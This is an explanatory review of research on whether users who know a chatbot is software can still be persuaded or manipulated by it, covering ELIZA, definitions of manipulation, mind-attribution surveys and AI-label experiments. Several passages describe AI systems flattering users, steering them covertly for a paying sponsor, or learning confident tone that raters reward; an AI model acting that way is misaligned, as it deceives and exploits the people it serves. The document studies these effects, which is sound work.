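# Susceptibility to manipulation by conversational AI among users who understand it is not a mind

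## What does it mean to know that a chatbot is not a mind, and what counts as being manipulated by one?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. A recommender system is a program that predicts what a person will like or respond to and orders its suggestions accordingly. People who use either usually know that it is software. Since about the time of the first chatbots, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how far knowing that nobody is there protects people from being persuaded, misled, or drawn into trusting a machine's answer over their own better judgement.

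### ELIZA and the secretary

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates a patient's statements as questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned a sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one, and put the pieces into a stock template. From "It seems that you hate me" it picked out "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and returned "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other word in place of "hate" the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on".

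Weizenbaum began that paper by predicting that once a program's workings are explained plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". His later reports suggest otherwise. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR quickly and deeply, and he described "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (passages reproduced in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston, 2024). The tendency to read understanding into a program's output has since become known as the ELIZA effect.

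Nearly all of this is anecdote, Weizenbaum's own word for the story of the secretary. He gave no count of the users who confided in the program, no transcript of what the secretary typed, and no record of what she believed. His account also changed. In the 1967 version she asked for a turn; in a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he said he called her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. Berry and Ciston, who studied records in the MIT archives, found that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of ELIZA's famous printed conversation, and that someone had cleaned up that conversation before it was published. They considered whether the women might be composites or inventions, but they think it clear that a secretary used the system. In August 2024 they added that they believe they know her name.

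Even if the story is true, it shows less than people take from it. Weizenbaum told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never leave the role, so some of the intimacy came from following instructions. The secretary could also have wanted privacy whatever she believed about the program. In the broadcast version, Weizenbaum was looking over her shoulder as she typed, and a person writing in a diary would want her employer to leave too. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA mentions subjects who were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human, but it gives no numbers for them either, and those subjects didn't yet know that they were talking to a program without a mind.

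Weizenbaum's explanation of why people feel understood by a program has held up better than his stories. Someone who tells a psychiatrist about a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for saying it, not that he has never heard of boats. A person talking to DOCTOR makes the same assumption, and so supplies the understanding himself. He keeps explaining away odd replies until his explanations become too strained or contradict each other. Weizenbaum saw that this mattered beyond therapy, because people were starting to base important decisions on computer output, and ELIZA had shown how easily a program could create an "illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment".

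### How chatbots and recommenders produce their output

A present-day chatbot runs on a language model rather than a script like ELIZA's. The model is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers developers have tuned on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Many systems also write out intermediate reasoning or consult a search engine while producing a reply. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate replies, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted ratings.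 The company that offers the chatbot usually also places its own instructions before the user's first message, where the user does not see them.

A recommender ranks items and need not write any text. It uses records of what people have clicked, watched or bought to estimate how likely a user is to respond to each item in the way the company measures, such as by clicking, buying or watching for another ten minutes. It shows the user the items with the highest estimates, then adds the user's reaction to the records, which affects the next list. The company chooses which response the system maximises, and the page of suggestions looks much the same whichever it chooses. A chatbot can also be combined with a recommender, as when a chatbot in an online shop puts the recommender's ranking into sentences.

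Training can introduce manipulative influence that no one planned. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that human text contains a good deal of manipulation for a language model to imitate, and that a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to win it by any means that work. A recommender rewarded for viewing time could gain more reward by steering a viewer into a very long series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. Carroll and colleagues also note that companies have had to deliberately lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait, which is some indirect evidence that their systems had learned to favour them.

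### Three things a user may know

Somebody who says "I know it's only a program" may know one or more of three things. She may know that the source is an AI, which is what an identity disclosure tells her. She may know how the system works, anywhere from a rough idea of next-word prediction to a specialist's understanding of the training. And she may know what the operator has set the system up to achieve, which is what an intent disclosure would tell her. Weizenbaum's secretary plainly knew that ELIZA was a machine. It is much less clear whether she knew how it worked, since watching Weizenbaum program it for months would not have taught her that. The question of purpose hardly arose, because ELIZA was not built to sell her anything.

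Knowing that a chatbot is not a mind doesn't reveal what instructions it has been given. Suppose an online retailer's shopping assistant is clearly labelled as AI, and a customer who builds language models for a living asks it for a quiet dishwasher under 600 dollars. The retailer has instructed the assistant, in a prompt she cannot see, to favour the brand that pays for placement among machines that fit the request, and to present it as the best match. The assistant recommends that brand and gives its correct noise rating and price. She may suspect that shops like to sell things, but her expertise doesn't let her work out which brand paid. A customer who knew nothing about language models but had read a notice that the brand pays for placement would be in a better position. Experimenters have built assistants with hidden sponsors to test whether shoppers notice.

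Knowledge of how a system works is also limited, since Carroll and colleagues observe that even the designers do not fully understand what such systems do. A system's purpose can be unclear too, because training can create incentives that no one wrote down. An operator who answered honestly about the system's aims could therefore still give an incomplete answer. Carroll and colleagues also list several things a person may not know (the decision procedure, the training process, the fact that a system is operating) and leave open which of them, if any, matters most for manipulation.

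Believing that a chatbot has no mind is different from knowing how it works. An engineer who knows every detail of its training may still suspect that it has feelings or consciousness, while a user who knows none of those details may flatly deny it. Researchers use the term "mind attribution" for the degree to which people ascribe mental states to a system. They usually separate intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience, such as feeling and consciousness, so their surveys allow a person to attribute a lot of intelligence to a chatbot and no experience. Whether any current AI has mental states is contested, but researchers who study influence don't need to settle that dispute, because their question is how people behave when they believe the system has none.

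### Persuasion, manipulation, over-reliance and plain error

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's attitude, belief or choice through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, and it makes up much or all of unfair persuasion. Writers on AI define it slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with "rational persuasion", where honest arguments lead people to beliefs that they authentically endorse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on the exploitation of weaknesses in people's judgement, and treats concealment as frequent but not essential.

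Users over-rely on a system when they accept output that is wrong and could have done better without it. This is narrower than moving towards a machine's answer, which psychologists study as anchoring and weight of advice, and which is often sensible. In a plain error, the output is false but nobody intended anything by it, and the user may have had no way of telling that it was false.

A chatbot that convinces a smoker to quit by giving her correct figures on lung disease is persuading her with reasons she can check and weigh, and few people would call that manipulation. But true statements can also be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and does it by talking about real recent crashes. A chatbot instructed to find ten true points for one side of a question and none for the other would be doing something similar,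 and a reader who checked every point would find nothing false.

A chatbot might confidently tell a user that her tax return is due a month later than it really is. If she has a letter from the tax office with the right date and goes by the chatbot anyway, she has over-relied on it. If she has no better source and the chatbot is usually right about such things, believing it is reasonable. Neither case seems to involve manipulation, because no one stood to gain from the wrong date. However, Carroll and colleagues pass on the suggestion that an authoritative tone fools the people who rate a chatbot's replies, so that training rewards the tone whether or not the content is correct. In that case, the tone that made the date believable may not be an accident, even though the error is.

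The paid dishwasher recommendation that the assistant presents as impartial is manipulation on almost any definition, because the retailer meant to steer the customer and hid the reason for the advice from her. Yet the dishwasher may be a good one, even the best for her money, in which case she has neither over-relied on the assistant nor been mistaken about dishwashers. An experiment that counts only bad choices would therefore miss this manipulation. Counting only changed minds would register it, but would not distinguish it from the case of the smoker who quit.

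### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

In the dishwasher case, a person supplied the intention. The harder case is a system that has learned to influence people in ways its designers never wanted. For example, a recommender might keep viewers up at night by making them angry, or a chatbot might have learned from its raters to flatter users. Can such a system manipulate people if software has no intentions?

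Some definitions of manipulation exclude anything a chatbot does. Carroll and colleagues quote one on which manipulation means "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting their weak points. A system with no intentions cannot do that, however much damage follows. This is the main objection to requiring intent, since the same behaviour would count as manipulative in a salesman. The requirement may be too strict for people as well. Carroll and colleagues summarise the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about the means. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots under the European Union's AI law, tries to keep the requirement by deriving intention from the designers, the product, the user, or the effects that somebody could have foreseen, as in the law of negligence. The paper acknowledges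 that this is harder when a system acts independently of its designer. Foreseeability works best in that case, but it tests whether a company was careless and hardly concerns intention at all.

A second family of accounts defines manipulation by concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition fits deception, misdirection, and the many ways in which the wording or order of options sways a choice. Oddly, it also implies that a user who knows exactly what a system is trying to do to her, and how, cannot be manipulated by it, so any influence it still has on her must be called something else.

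That consequence is hard to accept, because plenty of manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) raises this objection, noting that people commonly count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation even though they are hard not to notice. The same would apply to a chatbot that reproached users every time they said goodbye. One reply, which the entry credits to the philosopher Radim Belohrad, is that only the intent has to be hidden. A person may see that someone is trying to influence her but, because she doesn't know why, fail to ask whether she should resist. On this view, knowing a chatbot's purpose protects users, and knowing that it is an AI does little. The reply does not obviously account for guilt trips, because their purpose is usually as plain as the tactic.

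*(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk, 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence and does not require concealment. A manipulator uses whatever method gets the result, indifferent to whether it helps the other person see the reasons for doing the thing. Nagging and guilt-tripping both qualify. The account also suits machines rather well, since a recommender tuned for viewing time selects whatever keeps people watching and offers good reasons only if they have that effect. On this view, telling the user everything does not end the manipulation, because the method has not changed.

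One problem with this account is that much harmless influence is just as indifferent to reasons. When a restaurant plays slow music, for example, its guests linger. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which affect smokers without telling them anything new and do not clearly count as manipulation. It is also unclear who is being careless. Carelessness is normally a failing in someone who could have taken care, and if the software could not, the charge applies instead to the people who built it. They may well be the right people to blame, but then the account hasn't shown that the system itself manipulates.

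Carroll and colleagues propose four measurable criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. One can check this by drawing the causal paths from the system's outputs to its reward and looking for one that runs through the user's beliefs, moods or habits. They define intent without any claim about minds. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A rough test is to alter the situation so that the old behaviour no longer influences the user, and see whether the system finds another way to do it. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her, and harm means that she ends up worse off than if it had not acted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei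 and Gorman, 2023) uses the same functional notion of intent to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation, which matters for a law worded in terms of techniques used "purposefully".

The main objection to the scheme is that each criterion is hard to apply, and Carroll and colleagues raise most of the difficulties themselves. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in an AI system, but without that criterion, a system that tried a harmful tactic once, at random, while exploring would count as manipulative. Judging harm requires a baseline, but people change without any help from software, and nobody can say with authority what a user would have become with no recommender, or even whether "no recommender" means posts in order of date, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. Covertness brings back the problem of the guilt trip. The scheme classifies influence that a person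 is aware of as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. But coercion, on the definition Carroll and colleagues cite, means reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and a chatbot that nags does not do that, because the user can close the window whenever she likes. If the nagging works on her anyway, the scheme has no good name for what happened, which is a gap for anyone studying people who know what they are talking to.

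## Do people who deny that a chatbot has a mind trust it less?

Pollsters can find that most Americans ascribe some consciousness to chatbots, or that few do, depending on how they ask. Much of the press coverage goes back to a July 2023 survey in which the cognitive scientists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had US adults rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). One third chose 1. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* described the other two thirds as people who believe that chatbots are conscious in some form. But that group includes anyone who picked 2, and the average rating was only about 26. When they used the scale again a year later, 43% chose 1 and the median was 6, so about half of the sample put ChatGPT within five points of the bottom. Many of those people were allowing for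 the possibility that ChatGPT is conscious rather than saying they believed it.

### What surveys of mind attribution measure

A yes-or-no question gives much lower figures. Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has repeatedly asked nationally representative samples of Americans whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that one in five said yes in 2023. In the newest figures, from November 2026, about 17% of 1,344 adults said yes, compared with 18% in 2021 (Sentience Institute, *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare*, 2026). Many of the rest were unsure. In late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

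In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead asked AI researchers and US adults for the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience. They defined this as perceiving the world and having feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from a point of view of one's own. In May 2024, the median answer was 5% among the US adults who answered this question and 1% among AI researchers. The public's mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave high probabilities.

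None of these questions is about the chatbot a person talks to. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, came closer in May 2026 with a poll of 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of these, 60% agreed that AI has the capacity to think and reason, and 71% agreed that it gives them good advice. On whether it cares about their well-being, 36% agreed and 35% disagreed. Even if everyone who thought that AI cares also liked its advice, at least 35% of the sample valued the advice without agreeing that AI cares about them.

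Heavy users in the poll were far more likely than light users to agree that AI cares about them (53% against 12%). The national trend makes it less likely that talking to chatbots gradually convinces people that AI has a mind. Use of AI grew rapidly after 2023, yet the share of Americans who think some AI is sentient hardly changed. According to Sentience Institute, the share who ascribed emotions and feelings to AI rose between 2021 and 2023 and had fallen back to its 2021 level by 2026. Perhaps people who readily see minds in machines enjoy talking to them more, and so become heavy users. Use could also have had an effect that something else offset, such as news coverage that stresses how the systems work.

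People may also mean different things when they agree that a chatbot cares. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might hold. A respondent may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to an online community of enthusiasts. She may be imagining it for fun. She may have adopted it as a working assumption because she thinks it safer to treat doubtful cases as conscious. Or she may believe it, with anything from a weak half-belief to a delusion that no evidence can shift. Denials can also be hard to interpret. Peters points out that a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one. Studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on what people say, so they would miss this guilt.

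### Following advice from ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming compared what people said about ChatGPT's mind with what they did when it disagreed with them. In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited 500 US adults, matched to the census for age and gender, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded 90, nearly all for failing attention checks, leaving 410.

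Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch their own. These choices actually came from earlier participants who had answered the same questions, which let the researchers control their accuracy. In a separate part of the study, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness on the 100-point scale and then its capacity for 20 mental states. Ten of these related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and hope. About half of the participants did this part first.

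The advice contradicted the participant's own answer on about 39% of trials, and participants reversed their answer on 58% of those trials. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before seeing the advice to 63.1% afterwards, because the advice was no more accurate than their own answers. Since switching did not make participants less accurate on average, it is poor evidence of over-reliance. Anyone who assumed that ChatGPT would be more accurate about populations than they were had a sensible reason to defer to it. The task does measure how willing people are to replace their own answer with the machine's.

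People who denied that ChatGPT was conscious were no less willing to follow its advice. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching to its advice was −0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were roughly fifty times more probable if there was no relation than if there was a positive one. The analysis could not distinguish no relation from a slight negative one, even though the researchers increased the sample from the planned 200 participants to 500 to settle that question. The results from this task do not support the common worry that seeing a chatbot as conscious makes people follow its advice more.

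Ratings of the other mental states explain some of this. On average, participants gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated its intelligence higher switched to its answers considerably more often, while those who rated its experience higher switched somewhat less often. Consciousness ratings rose with both ratings, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the two relations may have offset each other.

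Ascribed intelligence would matter because knowledge and memory bear on whether a source is right about Colombia. A capacity for resentment does not, which explains why higher experience ratings did not increase switching, but not why they went with less of it. Colombatto and colleagues propose that people may regard an emotional machine as volatile or biased. They did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess, and the pattern may well be different for other kinds of advice. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. Someone who holds that view and denies that chatbots feel anything could reasonably trust ChatGPT on populations and ignore its advice about her marriage. An experiment on geography cannot show whether denying that chatbots have feelings protects her when the advice is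 personal.

### Why stated trust and behaviour came apart

At the end of the study, participants who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more, although they had not followed it more. The correlation with trust was clear for its advice in general (0.25) and weak for its advice on the task they had just done (0.11).

People's statements about trust are still informative, since stated trust in the task correlated with actual switching at 0.58, which is high for a comparison between a questionnaire and behaviour. People who said they trusted the advice mostly had followed it. Only the part of stated trust that went with seeing consciousness did not show up in their choices. Colombatto and colleagues note that earlier work also found that human-like features raise stated trust more than trusting behaviour. Perhaps "trust in general" also captures liking, or a sense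 that the system means well, neither of which helps with a factual question such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany.

Differences in users' habits may also explain some of the gap. Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and switched to its answers less. Using a digital assistant such as Siri or Alexa was associated with more switching, while frequency of chatbot use had no clear relation to either measure. The slight negative relation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice could therefore come from some difference between people who use companion apps and people who do not.

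The correlation doesn't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people defer to it, because the researchers only measured who already believed this, and those people may differ in many other ways. Someone unsure of her geography might both defer more and be more impressed by a machine that always has an answer. Enthusiasm for technology could also raise both her ratings and her switching. Or people who had followed the advice might have justified it to themselves by rating ChatGPT as clever. The random order of the two parts gives some reassurance on this last point, since participants who rated ChatGPT after the task gave it about the same intelligence (60) as those who rated it before (58), but it doesn't address the other explanations. To show that ascribed intelligence causes deference, an experimenter would have to change the belief, for instance by giving randomly chosen people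 a convincing account of what the system can and cannot do, and then count how often participants switch their answers.

The sample also limits what the experiment can show. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a nationally representative panel and to people on Prolific in late 2024. On Prolific, 11% said sentient AIs exist and 64% said they do not, compared with 17% and 45% in the representative panel. Prolific participants were also more likely to have ever had a conversation with a robot or AI (64% against 29%), and adjusting for demographic differences did not reliably close the gaps in attitudes. The experiment therefore probably had too many deniers and too few convinced believers. The median consciousness rating was 6, so the experiment gives little information about how people behave when they are sure that ChatGPT feels something. It is better evidence about people who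 think ChatGPT does not, who are the subject of this report.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

People defer to machines they consider clever and unfeeling, such as calculators, but it is stranger for them to be polite to one. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began testing whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. He and his colleagues Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber named this approach in a 1994 paper, *Computers Are Social Actors*.

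The best-known experiment concerns politeness. Students give kinder answers about a lesson when their teacher asks than when a colleague asks on her behalf. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had 30 people complete a task with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result. Concern for the programmer's feelings is unlikely to explain the difference, because both computers had the same programmer.

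B. J. Fogg and Nass tested flattery by a computer in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Forty-one people worked on a cooperative task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. Some of those who were praised believed that the praise reflected their performance, while others knew that it was unrelated. Even the second group felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got neutral feedback, and they reacted much like those who thought the praise was sincere. This is close to a direct test of whether knowing protects people, because this group knew both that the source was a machine and that the praise was empty. Present-day chatbots that agree with their users too readily do something similar, though their praise fits what the user has written.

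In their review of this research, *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon reported that their participants, experienced computer users, insisted afterwards that they would never treat a computer as a person and denied having done so. On this evidence, people who know that a machine has no feelings still apply social rules to it.

More recent evidence has weakened that conclusion. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study, and her participants did not treat the desktop computer like a human. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes ordinary. The original result may also have been less reliable than it looked, because with 30 people in three groups, a few generous raters can make a difference. A failed replication decades later is consistent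 with both explanations. If Heyselaar is right, familiarity protects people, and they may be starting to respond less socially to chatbots too. That would fit Sentience Institute's finding that Americans felt less socially connected to AI as the share ascribing feelings to it fell back after 2023.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, expects the opposite for chatbots. She argues that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies with something at stake, so human brains treat it as a sign of such a body. Masks, puppets and recorded voices are only partial exceptions, because a living person is behind each of them. Chatbots are the first things to produce all the signals without the body. She predicts that people will respond more strongly the more of these signals a system reproduces, regardless of what they believe about the system or how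 used to it they are. A text-based tutor from the 1990s produced few of them, so people's lack of politeness toward it in 2023 does not count much against her theory. But that makes it harder to explain why people were polite to it in the 1990s, and novelty cannot explain the difference under her theory.

Little of the evidence on current chatbots settles this. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how people judge language models and reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and autobiographical remarks make people ascribe more experience to the model. These signals matter, but they worked by changing what people said they believed, whereas Macrine's prediction is about responses that go against belief. The politeness experiment would be easy to adapt. After working with a chatbot, half the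 participants could rate it in the same conversation and half on a separate form. If those who flatly denied that it had feelings still rated it more kindly in the conversation, this would be much better evidence than another survey.

### Habit, alief and make-believe

If people do respond socially to chatbots they know have no mind, Nass and Moon would explain it as habit. They borrowed the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for cases where a few familiar cues set off a routine and people overlook signs that the routine doesn't apply. A computer that uses words, takes turns and fills a role such as tutor provides enough cues. The user knows that the computer has no feelings to hurt, but she isn't thinking about that at the time.

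If this is right, a notice that the chatbot is a program should make users less polite to it, by reminding them of something they know but aren't thinking about. The effect should be largest just after the notice and fade as their attention moves elsewhere, so a single line at the start of a long conversation would achieve little. The flattery experiment is hard for this account to explain, because the participants knew that the praise was empty and enjoyed it anyway. They may have stopped thinking about that by the time the praise appeared, but unless someone says in advance how long a reminder should last, that explanation could be made to fit any result.

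In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler described a gap between what people believe and how they react. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, but they still tremble. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an alief, an automatic combination of an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act that the surroundings set off regardless of what the person believes. Aliefs change through practice or a change in the surroundings, but argument has little effect on them. A user could similarly believe that a chatbot is software but have an alief that somebody is listening.

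On this account a reminder should do almost nothing, since the user already believes what it says. It could even backfire. Paul Rozin and other psychologists had people label bottles of sugar, and people were reluctant to eat from a bottle they had themselves labelled "sodium cyanide". A label reading "not sodium cyanide" also put them off. A chatbot that keeps saying it has no feelings may similarly keep the user thinking about feelings. Changing the cues should help, for example by removing the chatbot's name, its use of the first person and its chatty style, and experimenters can test this. Macrine's evolutionary argument leads her to the same recommendation, that designers should change the interface rather than rely on educating users.

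Critics doubt that alief is a distinct state. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argued in a 2012 reply to Gendler that more familiar states can explain the same cases, and the word may only name the gap it is supposed to explain. Alief also fits some cases better than others. A drop under one's feet can set off fear without any thought, but to enjoy a compliment on her essay, a user has to understand a sentence and apply it to herself, which seems hard to explain as an automatic association.

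A third explanation is that users are knowingly pretending. Peters lists "imaginative affirmation" among the attitudes users can take, in which a user imagines that the chatbot feels or understands because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. She can do this while believing that it doesn't, so she has no conflict to resolve. People do the same with cartoon characters. Weizenbaum's first users did this at his request when he told them to pretend that DOCTOR was a psychiatrist.

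Such a user learns nothing new from a reminder. It might spoil the game for a moment, or she might find it annoying or ignore it. Which of these happens in companion apps has to be tested, and people's feelings for a companion may not stay as playful as they began. If users are engaged in make-believe, they should also be able to stop when they want to, and the pretence should not affect their practical decisions. For Peters, this separates make-believe from belief. A user who turns down a job because the chatbot would be lonely is no longer only playing, as she might be when she says goodnight to it.

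That restriction makes the account hard to apply to the older experiments. People who are pretending generally know that they are, but Nass's participants denied treating the computer socially at all. The people whom Fogg and Nass flattered thought they had performed better, which is a judgement about themselves rather than part of a story about the computer. Make-believe probably explains much of how people talk to chatbots for fun, but much less of how chatbots affect people who use them for other reasons.

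Adding a reminder to the politeness experiment would help separate the three explanations. Some users would see the reminder immediately before giving the chatbot their rating of it, and others would not. If habit is responsible, the reminder should mostly remove users' kindness, and if alief is, the kindness should stay. Users who were pretending should readily say so when asked, and should drop the pretence if paid for an accurate rating.

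Advice-taking may not need any of these explanations. In the population task, people switched answers more when they thought ChatGPT was intelligent, and a notice that it has no feelings doesn't change that opinion. If the correlations Colombatto and colleagues found are causal, such a notice should hardly reduce how often people follow a chatbot's factual advice. People might even follow it slightly more often, because the notice would remove the suspicion that the chatbot has feelings.

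## Does telling people they are talking to an AI make it less persuasive?

The European Union and China have passed laws that require companies to tell people when content comes from an AI, and members of both houses of the US Congress have proposed similar ones, partly because people who know the source are expected to look at the message more critically. Most experiments have found that such a label makes people little or no harder to persuade. How strongly these results suggest that knowing makes little difference depends on what participants would have believed about the source without the label.

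### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a short message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Some readers were told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, some were told that a "policy expert" had written it, and some were shown no author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

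Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no author, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. They moved 1.04 points less than readers who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are therefore consistent with an AI label that removes up to about a sixth or a fifth of the persuasion, but not half.

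In this experiment, the AI label changed who people thought had written the message. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it. When the researchers dropped readers who did not believe their label, the advantage of the human label grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. But people who doubt a label may also be harder to persuade, so dropping them partly undoes the random assignment. Older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Party, education, experience with AI and knowledge of the topic made no clear difference.

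Both labels also presented their source favorably, and a plain "AI-generated" label might have been less persuasive than "expert AI model". Some other experiments have found that AI labels reduce persuasion. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset the effect.

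Readers also have to tell accurate messages from false ones, and a label may not help. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health, written by GPT-4 in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. A random selection carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

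The notice was meant to make readers more careful, but it made them worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. Without the notice, participants rated accurate posts more than 0.8 points above false ones. The notice lowered the ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7, so participants rated both about the same.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made false posts more credible because people think of machines as objective, and true posts less credible because people also think of machines as cold. It isn't clear why each stereotype would affect only one kind of post. Perhaps the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, which would pull both ratings towards the middle. Participants also knew in advance that some posts were wrong, so they may have treated the notice as a clue to which ones. The experiment measured credibility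 rather than persuasion, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that the two do not always go together in political messages. The experiment used only eight posts, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

### Chatbots that pass as human

People might react differently in a conversation, where the other party answers their objections and they may not want to lose face by giving in. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. The 955 people in the final sample then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which tried to argue them out of the belief with facts and evidence. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the others they were talking to an "expert", and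 also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style.

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the speaker's supposed identity nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayesian analysis favoured a model without these factors by more than 500,000 to 1, but that figure covers identity, style and all their combinations, so it overstates the evidence on identity alone.

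The researchers only partly succeeded in changing what people believed. In the expert group, 45% later wrote comments that clearly treated the other party as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many of them never believed they were talking to an expert, the experiment would understate any difference the belief makes. But the researchers still found no difference when they left out the people who suspected an AI.

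In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It introduced itself to 1,272 participants as an AI assistant and to 1,250 others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, Texas. Together, the two versions raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with an unrelated video. The difference between them was 0.00 points immediately afterwards, with a standard error of 0.033, and 0.018 points five weeks later. Given that standard error, Nicole could have been at most about a fifth more persuasive than the AI.

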